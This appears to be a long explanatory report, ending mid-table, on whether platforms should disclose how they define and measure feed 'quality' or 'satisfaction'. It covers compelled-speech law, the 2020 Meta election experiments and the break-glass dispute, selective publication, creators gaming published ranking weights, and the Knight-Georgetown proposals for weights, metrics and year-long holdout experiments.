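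Laws that require platforms to explain their ranking can be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Platforms argue that ranking is an editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of front page. They say that if a state can make a company explain what it considers "quality", it can also embarrass or investigate the company over the answer, and so pressure it to rank differently.

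A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, and California later agreed to drop those requirements.

Courts usually judge disclosure requirements for businesses under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. It lets the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on it to let most of Florida's general disclosure rules for platforms stand, though it blocked a requirement to explain every moderation decision. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024),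 the Supreme Court treated much content curation as protected expression, but expressly left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave.

The wording of a survey question, the cut-off for "satisfied", a weight of 0.5 and a 0.2% change in an experiment are facts, while YouTube's reasons for calling a legal video "borderline" are closer to the opinions in the California case. A law requiring a company to disclose the numbers behind a claim it had already made would therefore probably be easier to defend than one requiring it to explain what it means by quality. Courts could still find the numbers burdensome to produce, or hold that a weight is itself an editorial choice.

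### What lawsuits have revealed

Lawsuits over harm to young people have made public some team metrics that disclosure laws had not. When a group of states sued TikTok in October 2024, officials failed to properly black out parts of Kentucky's complaint. Those passages, reported by NPR and Kentucky Public Radio, described a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. In TikTok's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok judged the tool by measures of public trust, such as whether it improved the company's image through media coverage, and one project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". TikTok replied that the complaint took quotations and outdated documents out of context.

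Meta's internal research has also become public through litigation. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Its spokesman said the method was flawed, and participants who knew they had given up Facebook may well have expected to feel better. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers showed Mark Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 that set targets for increasing time spent. He answered that Meta had since changed its approach.

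Plaintiffs choose these documents to win a case, so they aren't a fair sample of what a company measured. They also tend to come out years late. But they include the metric a team used to judge its own product, which the published reports leave out.

A confidential TikTok review that Bloomberg reported in August 2026 is another example, though it came from a leak. Martin recounts that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators have asked TikTok to explain why it withheld the changes. A control group also lets a company test whether a safeguard works, but TikTok's 2025 risk report cited removals of other videos instead.

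## Why does an undisclosed definition make effects hard to evaluate?

When a company reports a "higher quality" feed, it is reporting a change in some number. Outsiders who don't know how the company defined that number may be unable to tell whether it measures quality, what a rise in it means, or what caused the rise. They may also not notice when the definition changes, and they see only the results the company decides to publish. Publishing the definition would solve some of these problems but only ease others.

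### Does the metric measure what it is named after?

To test a metric's construct validity, researchers compare its values with an independent measure of the same thing. For example, they could ask a sample of YouTube viewers which videos from the day before they were glad to have watched, then check whether those videos had scored high on "valued watchtime". They would need the scores as well as the definition, because the definition alone only lets them judge whether the metric is plausible.

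Stray pointed out in 2020 that Facebook had at least linked its "meaningful social interactions" to research on active and passive use, which gave outsiders something to dispute. YouTube had not explained which aspects of wellbeing it cared about, or why satisfaction was a good proxy for them. He also warned that a plausible metric can improve for a bad reason. Measured polarisation, for example, may fall only because minority voices have gone silent.

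Academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta could evaluate more because they had some of the company's scores. Meta's existing models predicted users' political leanings and classified posts as civic or non-civic. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the academics could not review the code for these models, but they could compare the predicted leanings with the politics survey participants reported. Researchers can therefore test whether such scores are valid without the code, provided they can get the scores and survey the same people.

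Some critics thought this left Meta with too much control. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer rejected Krause and colleagues' claim that such projects let industry partners control "the coding of variables". *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that findings are hard to replicate when they depend on a platform's own classifiers. Both sides have a point, because the academics reviewed the code Meta wrote for the project but not the older classifiers.

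### What does an improvement mean?

Suppose users of a video platform watch 100 minutes before a change in the ranking and 100 minutes after it:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes that viewers rate four stars or more | 50 | 45 | −10% |
| Minutes from channels the company has approved | 40 | 60 | +50% |

"Quality" has dropped by 10% if it means highly rated minutes, but risen by 50% if it means minutes from approved channels. The company could truthfully announce the 50% rise, and a reader who took "quality" to mean viewers' opinions would wrongly believe that those opinions had improved.

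A third definition might count only minutes that meet both conditions. Readers can't calculate that total from the table because it doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. The total could have fallen from 40 minutes to 5 or risen from 0 to 45. Even someone who knew the other two results would have to ask the company for this one.

The election research contains a similar real case. González-Bailón and colleagues counted about 114,000 widely shared Facebook posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Individual users, rather than Pages or Groups, had started 89% of them. The project also had a second measure, "untrustworthy" sources, which covered Pages, Groups and websites with at least two false ratings but not individual users. Only about 16,000 of the 114,000 posts also met this definition, and users had started 3% of those. The choice of definition therefore changes whether misinformation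 appears to come mostly from users or almost entirely from Pages and Groups. A platform that removed everything from "untrustworthy" sources would have left 86% of the false posts in place.

The unit counted can matter as much as the category. Another paper from the project concluded that Facebook's ranking added to the political segregation of news audiences. Messing, in a letter to *Science*, argued that this did not hold when researchers counted individual links instead of whole websites. The two counts can differ because liberals and conservatives may visit the same site to read different articles. The research team replied that Messing had acknowledged statistically significant differences.

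### Different causes, the same feed

Suppose angry political posts fall from 20% of a feed to 10%. A researcher who also recorded a chronological feed over the same period could narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| The company lowers the weight on replies | Falls | No change |
| The company adds a rule that demotes angry posts | Falls | No change |
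| Users reply to angry posts less, so the model predicts fewer replies | Falls | No change |
| Creators write fewer angry posts | Falls | Falls |

The comparison separates the last cause from the others but can't distinguish among the first three. Published weights and rules would help with that but wouldn't be enough on their own. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* that a high weight on some type of content doesn't mean users will see much of it, because that also depends on how much of it other people produce.

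Knowing what caused an improvement helps predict whether it will last. It may last if creators have changed their habits, but a company can switch off a demotion rule overnight. Facebook seems to have done something like this in 2020. González-Bailón and colleagues found that the number of widely shared false posts fell by about 90% between July and the start of December, while political posts fell by about 70% and all widely shared posts by about 30%. Daily views of the false posts dropped from roughly 50 million to almost none just before the election on 3 November. In early to mid-December, as Facebook withdrew temporary measures, the number of widely shared false posts rose about tenfold.

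The researchers had no complete record of what Facebook had done. They inferred that moderation was the main cause, because interest in politics normally rises before an election and a surge in December is unusual. This inference is sensible, but they acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of ranking, moderation, posting habits and the size of people's networks.

### The 2020 election experiments

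The election project was the best opportunity outsiders have had to study a large platform from the inside. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school of one lead author, Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

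Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the studies rigorous and transparent but also said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence" of the researchers. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes both judgements and summarises the main experiments:

| What the experiment changed | Effect on the feed or on users | Effect on polarisation |
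|---|---|---|
| Sorted posts by time instead of by predicted engagement | On Facebook, untrustworthy content up by more than two-thirds and uncivil content down by almost half | Not significant |
| Removed reshared posts | Less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources | Not significant |
| Showed fewer posts from like-minded sources | Such posts down by about a third | Not measurable |
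| Paid people to leave Facebook for six weeks | Knowledge of recent news down by 0.098 SD | Not significant |

The first experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Because its control group kept Facebook's ordinary ranking, readers took the result as a comparison between a chronological feed and "the algorithm". The ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so the algorithm seemed to protect people from misinformation.

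In a letter in *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the algorithm had changed. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, some of which reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. The 2023 paper on the experiment did not report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the reported 40.9%.

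The size of that part can be estimated roughly. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days remained on 3 November. If the cut applied only on those days, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 68, and the gap would have been 32%.

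This calculation assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed and that both datasets measured the same thing. The measures were not quite the same, because Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news websites, while the experiment used fact-checkers' verdicts on posts. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the drop. On either estimate, the ordinary ranking would have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, so the critique affects the size of the result more than its direction.

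The emergency changes may matter more for polarisation. If they calmed the control group's feeds, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm and could have missed an effect of the normal one. Bagchi and colleagues raise this possibility for the study's other results but did not test it, and their data include no measure of attitudes.

The researchers stood by their conclusions. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports their reply that the results concerned the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that the original paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. This is a fair defence of the experiment. Both groups lived through the same events, so random assignment still worked and the difference between them was real. But readers could not have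 known from the general warning that the comparison was unusual. *Science* published an editorial to make the caveat more prominent, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Accounts differ on what Meta told its partners. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. González-Bailón and colleagues write that the academics asked Meta for more details but did not receive them.

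Some details came out through a leak. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes a memo from the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. He helped to write the memo, which covers 12 of the 63 changes. One change reduced a post's distribution in proportion to a classifier's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post with a 40% score would lose 40% of its distribution. Facebook withdrew this rule in early December and restored it after 6 January. On 30 November, also during the experiment, it stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud.

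Researchers who lack the full list have had to guess when the measures applied. Bagchi and colleagues looked at the period from 3 November to 8 March. González-Bailón and colleagues estimated from public sources that the first period of intense measures ran from 9 October to 10 December. They also thought Facebook's regular ranking policies had not changed significantly, and cited another study that found only minimal effects from a measure to promote credible news. These accounts may describe different measures, but only Meta can say which ones were active on a given day.

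Bagchi and colleagues identify an imbalance behind the dispute. The academics registered their plans before the experiment began, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore make its ranking look better during the study. They present this as a risk and don't accuse Meta of doing it, and the unrest around the election is reason enough for the emergency measures.

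Nobody can now rerun the experiment with the ordinary ranking of 2020. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, two years before the results appeared. Readers in 2023 could have used a dated log of major changes to see what the experiment had compared, even though a rerun would still have been impossible.

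### Choosing which results to publish

In 2020, Stray found no public evaluation of Facebook's wellbeing metric or YouTube's satisfaction metric. He wrote that both metrics had presumably risen, but that neither company had said by how much or what had happened to broader outcomes such as life satisfaction. YouTube's engineers had published the effect of one new network on survey ratings, but not the effect of making satisfaction a goal. Facebook did have a relevant result from its 2018 comparison, which found no difference in general wellbeing after six months of the new ranking.

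Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that they know of no published Facebook research on an intervention that failed or did harm. They discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported less hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech had peaked in 2020 and was already declining on all platforms, so almost any measure might have appeared to work. Without the company's records, readers can't know whether the bans were its first attempt or only the first with a good result.

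The difference matters because a useless change can look beneficial by chance. Suppose a company tries 20 useless changes, each with a 5% probability of looking beneficial. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that result, its paper can mislead readers even if every detail is accurate.

A company can also make an effect look larger by choosing when to start measuring. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise research by Twitter (now X) on user-written fact-checking notes because it measured the fall in engagement only after a note appeared, when most of the sharing was over. If a note appeared after 900 of the 1,000 shares a false post would otherwise have received, and halved the rest, it would cut later sharing by 50% but total sharing by only 5%.

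They find a similar asymmetry in statistical standards. One Meta paper on benefits to wellbeing accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. The election project used stricter corrections because it tested many outcomes. Leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by an estimated 2.6%, which was significant before correction (p = 0.015) but not after (0.076 against a threshold of 0.05). Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the objection is to the looser standard used for good news.

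Academic authorship doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had industry ties that researchers should have disclosed, and that they left most of these ties undisclosed. Readers need to know about such ties to judge which questions researchers may have avoided, even though a tie is not evidence that a result is wrong.

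If a company published a metric's definition before seeing the results, it could not choose between "highly rated minutes" and "approved minutes" afterward, but it could still keep its failures private. An agreement to publish whatever a study finds is a more direct remedy. The election project had such an agreement, and it produced some results that Meta had little reason to welcome. For instance, people who left Facebook before the election reported a slightly better emotional state, by 0.06 SD.

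### Measuring effects without knowing the objective

Doctors can establish that a drug works before they know how it works. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) draw on the history of public health to apply this reasoning to platforms. They argue that society first needs to be able to observe harm, and that a full causal explanation can come later. They propose that companies test product changes in randomised trials, measure outcomes such as mental health and social trust, and drop changes that do harm.

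The company's own definition of satisfaction hardly matters for this purpose. Someone who wants to know whether people regret their time on X can ask them without waiting for X to define "unregretted user-seconds". This argument is valid but limited, and outside researchers have several ways to act on it.

**Test accounts** show how recommendations respond to behaviour that the researcher controls. Researchers used them to find that TikTok gave false reasons for its recommendations, which a survey of ordinary users could not have established as clearly. But test accounts can't show how users feel, and they may not behave like real people, as YouTube objected in response to the outside audit of its borderline videos.

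**Data donation** replaces the artificial user with volunteers who share what they see. Researchers used donated feeds to find that X's ranking amplified posts that conflicted with users' own values, but they could not tell which part of the formula was responsible. Volunteers may also differ from other users. Stray and colleagues add that platforms can block the donation tools or dismiss the findings because the data are incomplete. They concede that the data often are incomplete, and they want more disclosure for that reason.

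Findings about what a feed "amplifies" also depend on what the feed is compared with. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust* calls the term imprecise and quotes the statistician Dean Eckles, who says that measuring amplification is "not a trivial task that platforms have simply neglected". A chronological feed is a common baseline, but it favours whoever posts most often.

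Researchers who re-rank posts in the browser know their ranking rule completely and can compare results with a randomly chosen control group. Researchers used this method to link hostile political posts on X to colder feelings towards the other party. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) stresses that this is unusual, because experiments on real platforms generally need the company's cooperation. However, such an experiment measures the effect of the researchers' rule, applied to posts the platform has already selected. It shows that the platform could do better on the outcome studied, but it doesn't reveal what the platform is trying to do.

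Undisclosed changes can also affect independent experiments. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested whether prompts could change whom followers of misinformation accounts follow on X, and found that they did not. X was altering its recommendations during the experiment. As in the 2020 studies, a control group protects the comparison from such changes, but they make it harder to know whether the result would hold under another version of the system.

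Independent surveys measure outcomes that logs don't record. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that the 2026 study of X's effect on political views surveyed users before and after they switched feeds, without the company's help. The lasting influence it found is a reason, independent of the emergency measures, to doubt the null results of 2020. But the study can't show which weight or rule in X's feed was responsible.

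Surveys can also help estimate a platform's effects when researchers can't assign users to groups. Stray describes a design from an engineering standard, IEEE 7010, that compares users with non-users before and after an algorithmic change. If users' average life satisfaction fell from 7.0 to 6.8 out of 10 while non-users' fell from 7.0 to 6.9, the estimated effect would be −0.1. Researchers must know when the change happened, which platforms seldom announce, and must assume that satisfaction would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Stray knew of no published example in 2020.

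Any experiment on individuals may miss effects on society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes each person experiences separately, but are a poor way to study outcomes like national polarisation. In the 2020 experiment, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook had ranked. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such a person to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Publishing every weight would not have solved this problem.

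Of these methods, only **regulated data access** can reach the company's own metric. The European Commission used it for its preliminary finding that TikTok's feed prioritizes viewing time over users' stated wishes, but outsiders can't yet check the Commission's methods. Approved researchers could publish their own methods, but only for questions that Article 40 covers.

With such access, researchers could give a platform's users an independent survey and compare each person's answers with the satisfaction score the company predicted for them. A strong correlation would support the company's claim to be measuring satisfaction. If the correlation were only 0.2, the figure one platform reported for its own survey predictions, a rise in the company's metric would be weak evidence that any particular user was more satisfied.

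## Would fuller disclosure invite gaming, and what should it contain?

Researchers need definitions and scores that companies have mostly kept private to check a satisfaction score against an independent survey. The companies' most serious reason for withholding them is gaming, which means changing an item to raise its score without making it better for the people who see it.

### The case for secrecy

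Creators can use published weights to decide which user actions to encourage. In X's August 2026 code, a predicted copy of a post's link has 40 times the weight of a predicted like, which gives authors a strong reason to persuade followers to copy links. Spammers may benefit most, because they post in bulk and can adapt at once. Facebook said in 2021 that publishing its weights would help people with bad intentions, and X withheld its weights in January 2026 "for security reasons".

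The argument that disclosure invites gaming is strongest for rules that detect abuse. Mick reports that X's code contains a rule, currently switched off, that would cut a post's score by 70% for people who don't follow its author if it got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. If X switched the rule on, someone whose post had 10 reposts and 100 likes could escape it by buying 43 more likes.

Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. They may find good weights only after months of experiments, and a rival could copy the result without repeating that work. Team metrics can reveal even more. Moehring and colleagues point out that a company may set a target for a feature it hasn't launched, and that publishing the target would reveal its plans.

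People who don't know the context can also misread the numbers. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, warned other creators that "one report can destroy your entire post", which repeats the mistake behind the claim that a report cancels 468 likes. Even a correct number can give the wrong impression. According to Mick, X raised its penalty for "not interested" by 29%, from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in early December. But the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to 79.

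These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The risk that numbers will mislead is a reason to publish more context. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to hide a survey question, which the company shows to thousands of users anyway. It is a stronger reason to hide weights, although a rival would gain little by copying X's weight for a reply without the model whose predictions that weight multiplies. The risk of gaming is harder to judge because it depends on how creators respond.

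### Choosing weights when creators respond

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) models ranking as a contest between two producers with one item each. One item is worth more to the user than the other. The platform predicts several behaviours for each item and ranks the items by a weighted sum of those predictions. Both producers know the weights and can put effort into raising any behaviour, but this effort never improves the item. Each producer wants to rank first, and the user is better off when the more valuable item ranks first.

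Behaviours differ in three ways:

- **Value-faithfulness** is how much higher the behaviour's expected score is for the better item than for the worse one, before any manipulation.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how much it costs a producer to manipulate the behaviour.
- **Noise** is the variance of the errors in predicting the behaviour, which tends to be larger when the platform has less data.

The best weights for the user are proportional to

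value-faithfulness ÷ noise

A behaviour that is strong evidence of value can therefore deserve a small weight if the platform predicts it badly. This matters for satisfaction surveys because platforms collect few answers.

Producers choose how much to manipulate each behaviour by comparing the gain with the cost. At equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing its plan, each spends

effort = f × weight ÷ cost

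on each behaviour. Here f measures how likely the contest is to be so close that a little extra effort would decide it.

Suppose the platform can use clicks and bookmarks. Clicks have a value-faithfulness, noise and manipulation cost of 1 each. Bookmarks have a value-faithfulness of 2, a noise of 4 and a manipulation cost of 4. The best weights for the user are in the ratio 1 ÷ 1 to 2 ÷ 4, so clicks get two-thirds of the weight. The table compares this choice with two others. Its manipulation costs are in units where ranking first is worth 1.

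| Weight on clicks and bookmarks | Chance that the better item ranks first | Each producer's manipulation cost | Same chance if the worse item's producer can fake clicks at a quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ and ⅓ | 84% | 0.008 | 78% |
| ⅓ and ⅔ | 80% | 0.002 | 80% |
| 1 and 0 | 76% | 0.024 | 54% |

The second column is the same as it would be without manipulation. Manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they put in the same effort and their efforts cancel out. In this model, gaming a known formula wastes producers' effort but does not harm the user. Producers would prefer more weight on bookmarks because they would then gain less from manipulation.

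The assumption of equal costs favours disclosure, since a spam operation may be able to fake clicks far more easily than an honest creator. The last column shows the results without that assumption, with the model's other equations unchanged. A formula based only on clicks then does little better than chance, while one that relies mainly on bookmarks performs almost as well as before. The best weights for the user also change, because a behaviour's resistance to manipulation now matters to the user as well as to producers.

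The example supports the companies' fear of gaming, but it also suggests that they could put less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake instead of relying on secrecy. It can't show whether hiding a given set of weights would help, because the producers in the model always know them.

Milli and colleagues also tested the user's side of the theory on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They used the "love" reaction as a stand-in for value and estimated how closely each of six reactions tracked value and how noisy each was. They then ranked each month's widely viewed links from 2017 with weights estimated from the month before. Their rankings had more estimated value than rankings using Facebook's weights, which gave every emoji five times the weight of a like. Their rankings also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites, although the researchers had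 not optimized for either.

The reduction in misinformation is more convincing than the improvement in value, because fact-checkers judged misinformation independently of the "love" reaction. But the ranking existed only on the researchers' computers, so publishers could not respond to it and the test could not show whether they would game it. The researchers consider resistance to manipulation the hardest of the three properties to measure, and suggest asking producers what they do to rank higher.

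### When people have to guess the rule

When a formula is hidden, people still respond to what they think it is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies the consequences of this for decisions such as bank loans, where applicants can alter their records to look more creditworthy.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of at least 600 and knows that applicants can inflate their scores by up to 50 points. If it sets the threshold at 650 and publishes it, exactly the applicants with true scores of at least 600 can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes.

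Now suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 640. Those with true scores from 600 to 639 inflate them only to 640, and those from 640 to 649 see no need to inflate theirs. The bank rejects them all, so a 10-point mistake about the threshold leads to wrong decisions across a 50-point range. If applicants had guessed 660 instead, only those from 600 to 609 would have been wrongly rejected, because they would have thought they couldn't reach the threshold.

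Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when applicants guess the rule − error rate when they know it

They prove that secrecy must raise the error rate if it changes the decision for a share of applicants more than twice the error rate of the published rule. For example, if the published rule is wrong for 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the decision for 12%, secrecy can correct at most 5%. At least 7% then go from a right decision to a wrong one, so the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

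The researchers then simulated applicants' behaviour using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. When applicants had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Even after each had seen 4,096 results, it reduced accuracy by about 4 points. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the qualified ones missed out on a loan they would have received under the published rule. Those with few connections on the site were at a particular disadvantage because they had fewer results to learn from.

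Ghalme and colleagues also found that a hidden rule did better than a published one in some cases, because people's wrong guesses about the rule happened to correct its mistakes. Their main results assume that the firm has already allowed for gaming, as the bank did by raising its threshold. A company that published a badly designed formula might make it easier to exploit.

A feed also differs from a loan office because one post can rise only if another falls. Still, the mechanism plausibly applies to creators. Someone who makes good videos may start shouting in the mistaken belief that the ranking rewards it, and lose viewers for no benefit. Creators with contacts at the company, or the money to run their own tests, will guess better. Secrecy may therefore hide a formula from newcomers more than from professional manipulators.

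### What creators did with X's weights

X's release on 13 August gave creators a formula they could read and respond to. Advice appeared the same day, when Malk wrote that most people were "still optimizing for likes" and that this was why nobody saw their posts. Four days later, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on a reporter's summary of the weights as a guide to what to post. By the end of the month, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, had advised people promoting music on native video, reply loops and link penalties.

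This shows that people wanted to use the weights, but not that they succeeded. None of these writers compared posts before and after the release. A rise in copied links would also be hard to interpret, since a creator could cause it either by writing useful posts or by begging people to copy the links.

The timing of X's countermeasures weakly supports the companies' fear. According to Mick, X added its labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks on 19 November, about three months after publishing the weights. But gaming was already a problem before X published them. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reported in July that X was using its Grok model to identify accounts that solicited engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme for creators. Facebook's users had likewise posted one-character comments to push posts up the feed while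 its weights were still secret.

Publication can also expose mistakes in the defences against gaming. Mick describes 30-day labels, such as "fast reply spam", that X's system could apply to people who were just answering replies to their own posts. Large accounts were already exempt, and X extended the exemption to everyone else in early December. Without public code, the owner of a small account with such a label would have had trouble finding out why their posts had lost reach.

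The evidence so far justifies some secrecy about detection thresholds, which are easy to evade once known, but it gives much less reason to hide how a company defines satisfaction. A creator can't choose which viewers receive a randomly assigned survey, and faking many of their answers is harder than buying likes. Creators could still urge fans to give five stars, so the company would have to watch for sudden jumps in ratings.

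### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

The most detailed proposals come from *Better Feeds*, the 2025 report by Moehring and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute. It recommends that platforms publish the data that goes into their rankings, the weights, the metrics they use for long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build recommenders. Moehring and colleagues examined the disclosures platforms had made under EU law and found nothing about the metrics used to judge either systems or teams.

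For weights, the group offers a solution to the problem of scale. A platform that measures time in seconds instead of minutes can divide the weight by 60 without changing the ranking. The group would therefore have platforms multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the prediction it applies to. The table does this for four of X's August weights, using invented standard deviations:

| Prediction | Published weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
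|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on the post | 0.004 | 15 | 0.060 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |

A report's raw weight is 58,500 times that of a second of viewing, but after the adjustment it has less than half the influence of viewing time. Rare reactions can still determine how particular posts rank, so a full disclosure would give both the raw weights and the adjusted figures.

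To avoid disputes over trade secrets, the group doesn't ask for exact weights. Platforms would report only the quartile each adjusted weight falls in and the overall distribution of weights. This would show whether a satisfaction term was among the most influential, but often not whether it could change the order of two items. In the report's first worked example, satisfaction changed the order only if its weight was above ⅔, and a single quartile could include weights above and below that value.

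If a platform trains a neural network to score items directly, the group asks it to explain how it built the training labels or the reward. If a platform uses different formulas for different users or items, the group also asks it to publish when each formula applies. X, for example, gives more weight to replies between people who follow each other.

Platforms would choose their own metric of long-term value but explain how they calculate it, for which users and over what period. Regulators could then check the results with their own surveys, which need no access to the platform. Britain and Australia already survey people regularly about their experiences online. Moehring and colleagues also cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted that TikTok, X and Snapchat had been invented, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. A result like this can cast doubt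 on a company's claims, although people may regret that a platform was invented because of its effect on society and still value their own time on it.

For team metrics, the group would let authorities grant exceptions for sensitive product plans. It also wants independent audits, since a company could publish one set of targets and pay its staff according to another.

### Year-long holdout experiments

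The group's other main proposal would require platforms to run a continuous holdout experiment and publish the combined results. Each year, platforms would have to start a new set of users and keep them on the old design for at least 12 months. They would have to report at least three kinds of outcome: how many people still use the platform, what they say about it in surveys, and broader measures such as wellbeing or conflict.

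Requiring a company to publish the overall effect of a year's changes, good or bad, addresses selective publication better than requiring a list of weights. Minnesota's 2024 law instead requires platforms to disclose every product experiment on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. That would give researchers more detail about individual changes, but they might struggle to find the important ones among the tens of thousands of experiments a platform may run in a year.

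A company could still manipulate a holdout. If it stopped retraining the old system's models, their recommendations would become stale and the new system would look better. The group therefore wants an outside auditor to inspect both systems and check that the users assigned to each are alike. It also recommends including extra minors and extremely heavy users, because an average can hide harm to a small share of users.

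Holdouts also raise an ethical problem. TikTok, for example, withheld protective changes from about 10% of its users. The group would let platforms give everyone a change meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, provided it isn't also designed to raise engagement or revenue. This exception is sensible, but it keeps the effect of those safeguards out of the yearly result.

Even an honestly reported holdout has limits. It compares this year's system with last year's, so a platform could report steady progress from a very poor start. It also measures the combined effect of hundreds of changes, so readers can't tell which helped. And like other experiments on individual users, it can miss changes in what creators post.

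### Information pages, labels and pilot studies

Other proposals involve less data or a different kind of access. Mozilla has called for information pages that explain a recommender in one place. These pages take little work to produce, and would help most if platforms kept earlier versions available so that readers could see when a definition changed. But without required fields, a page can be as vague as the ones platforms already publish.

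A nutrition-style label would show users a few standard figures, such as the share of viewing that people later said they were glad of. These figures would make platforms easier to compare, though the comparison would be meaningless if each company chose its own survey question. They would also become targets, and Goodhart's law would apply to them as it does to any ranking metric.

One proposal made to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is to test research access in small pilot studies before governments write general rules. Researchers could use a pilot to check whether a company's satisfaction score predicts anything outside the company. However, a company willing to take part may not be typical. The 2020 election project also showed how much influence a partner company can keep even without a veto over the findings.

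The table compares the proposals by the problem each would help to solve:

| Proposal | Problem it helps with | Main cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and weights | Telling apart different causes of the same feed | Updating the list whenever the formula changes | Companies: gaming and trade secrets |
| Definition of the value metric | Knowing what an improvement means | Small, if the metric exists | Companies: forced speech, in the United States |
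| Team metrics | Seeing which goal wins in a conflict | Audits | Companies: product plans |
| Audited holdout | Selective publication | Running two systems for a year | Companies: expense; users: delayed improvements |
| Information page | Unannounced changes of definition | Small | Researchers: too vague |
| Standard label | Comparing platforms | Agreeing on one survey | Companies: one question can't suit every service |
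| Pilot study | Construct validity | Staff time and protection of users' data | Researchers: company influence |

A published definition would be the cheapest place to begin, because the company must already have one in order to calculate the metric.

### A disclosure filled in

A useful disclosure could fit on one page. Suppose an invented video service says that it ranks for "satisfied viewing". It might publish this:

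| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Question | "Yesterday you watched this video. Are you glad you did?" Five answers; the top two count as satisfied. |
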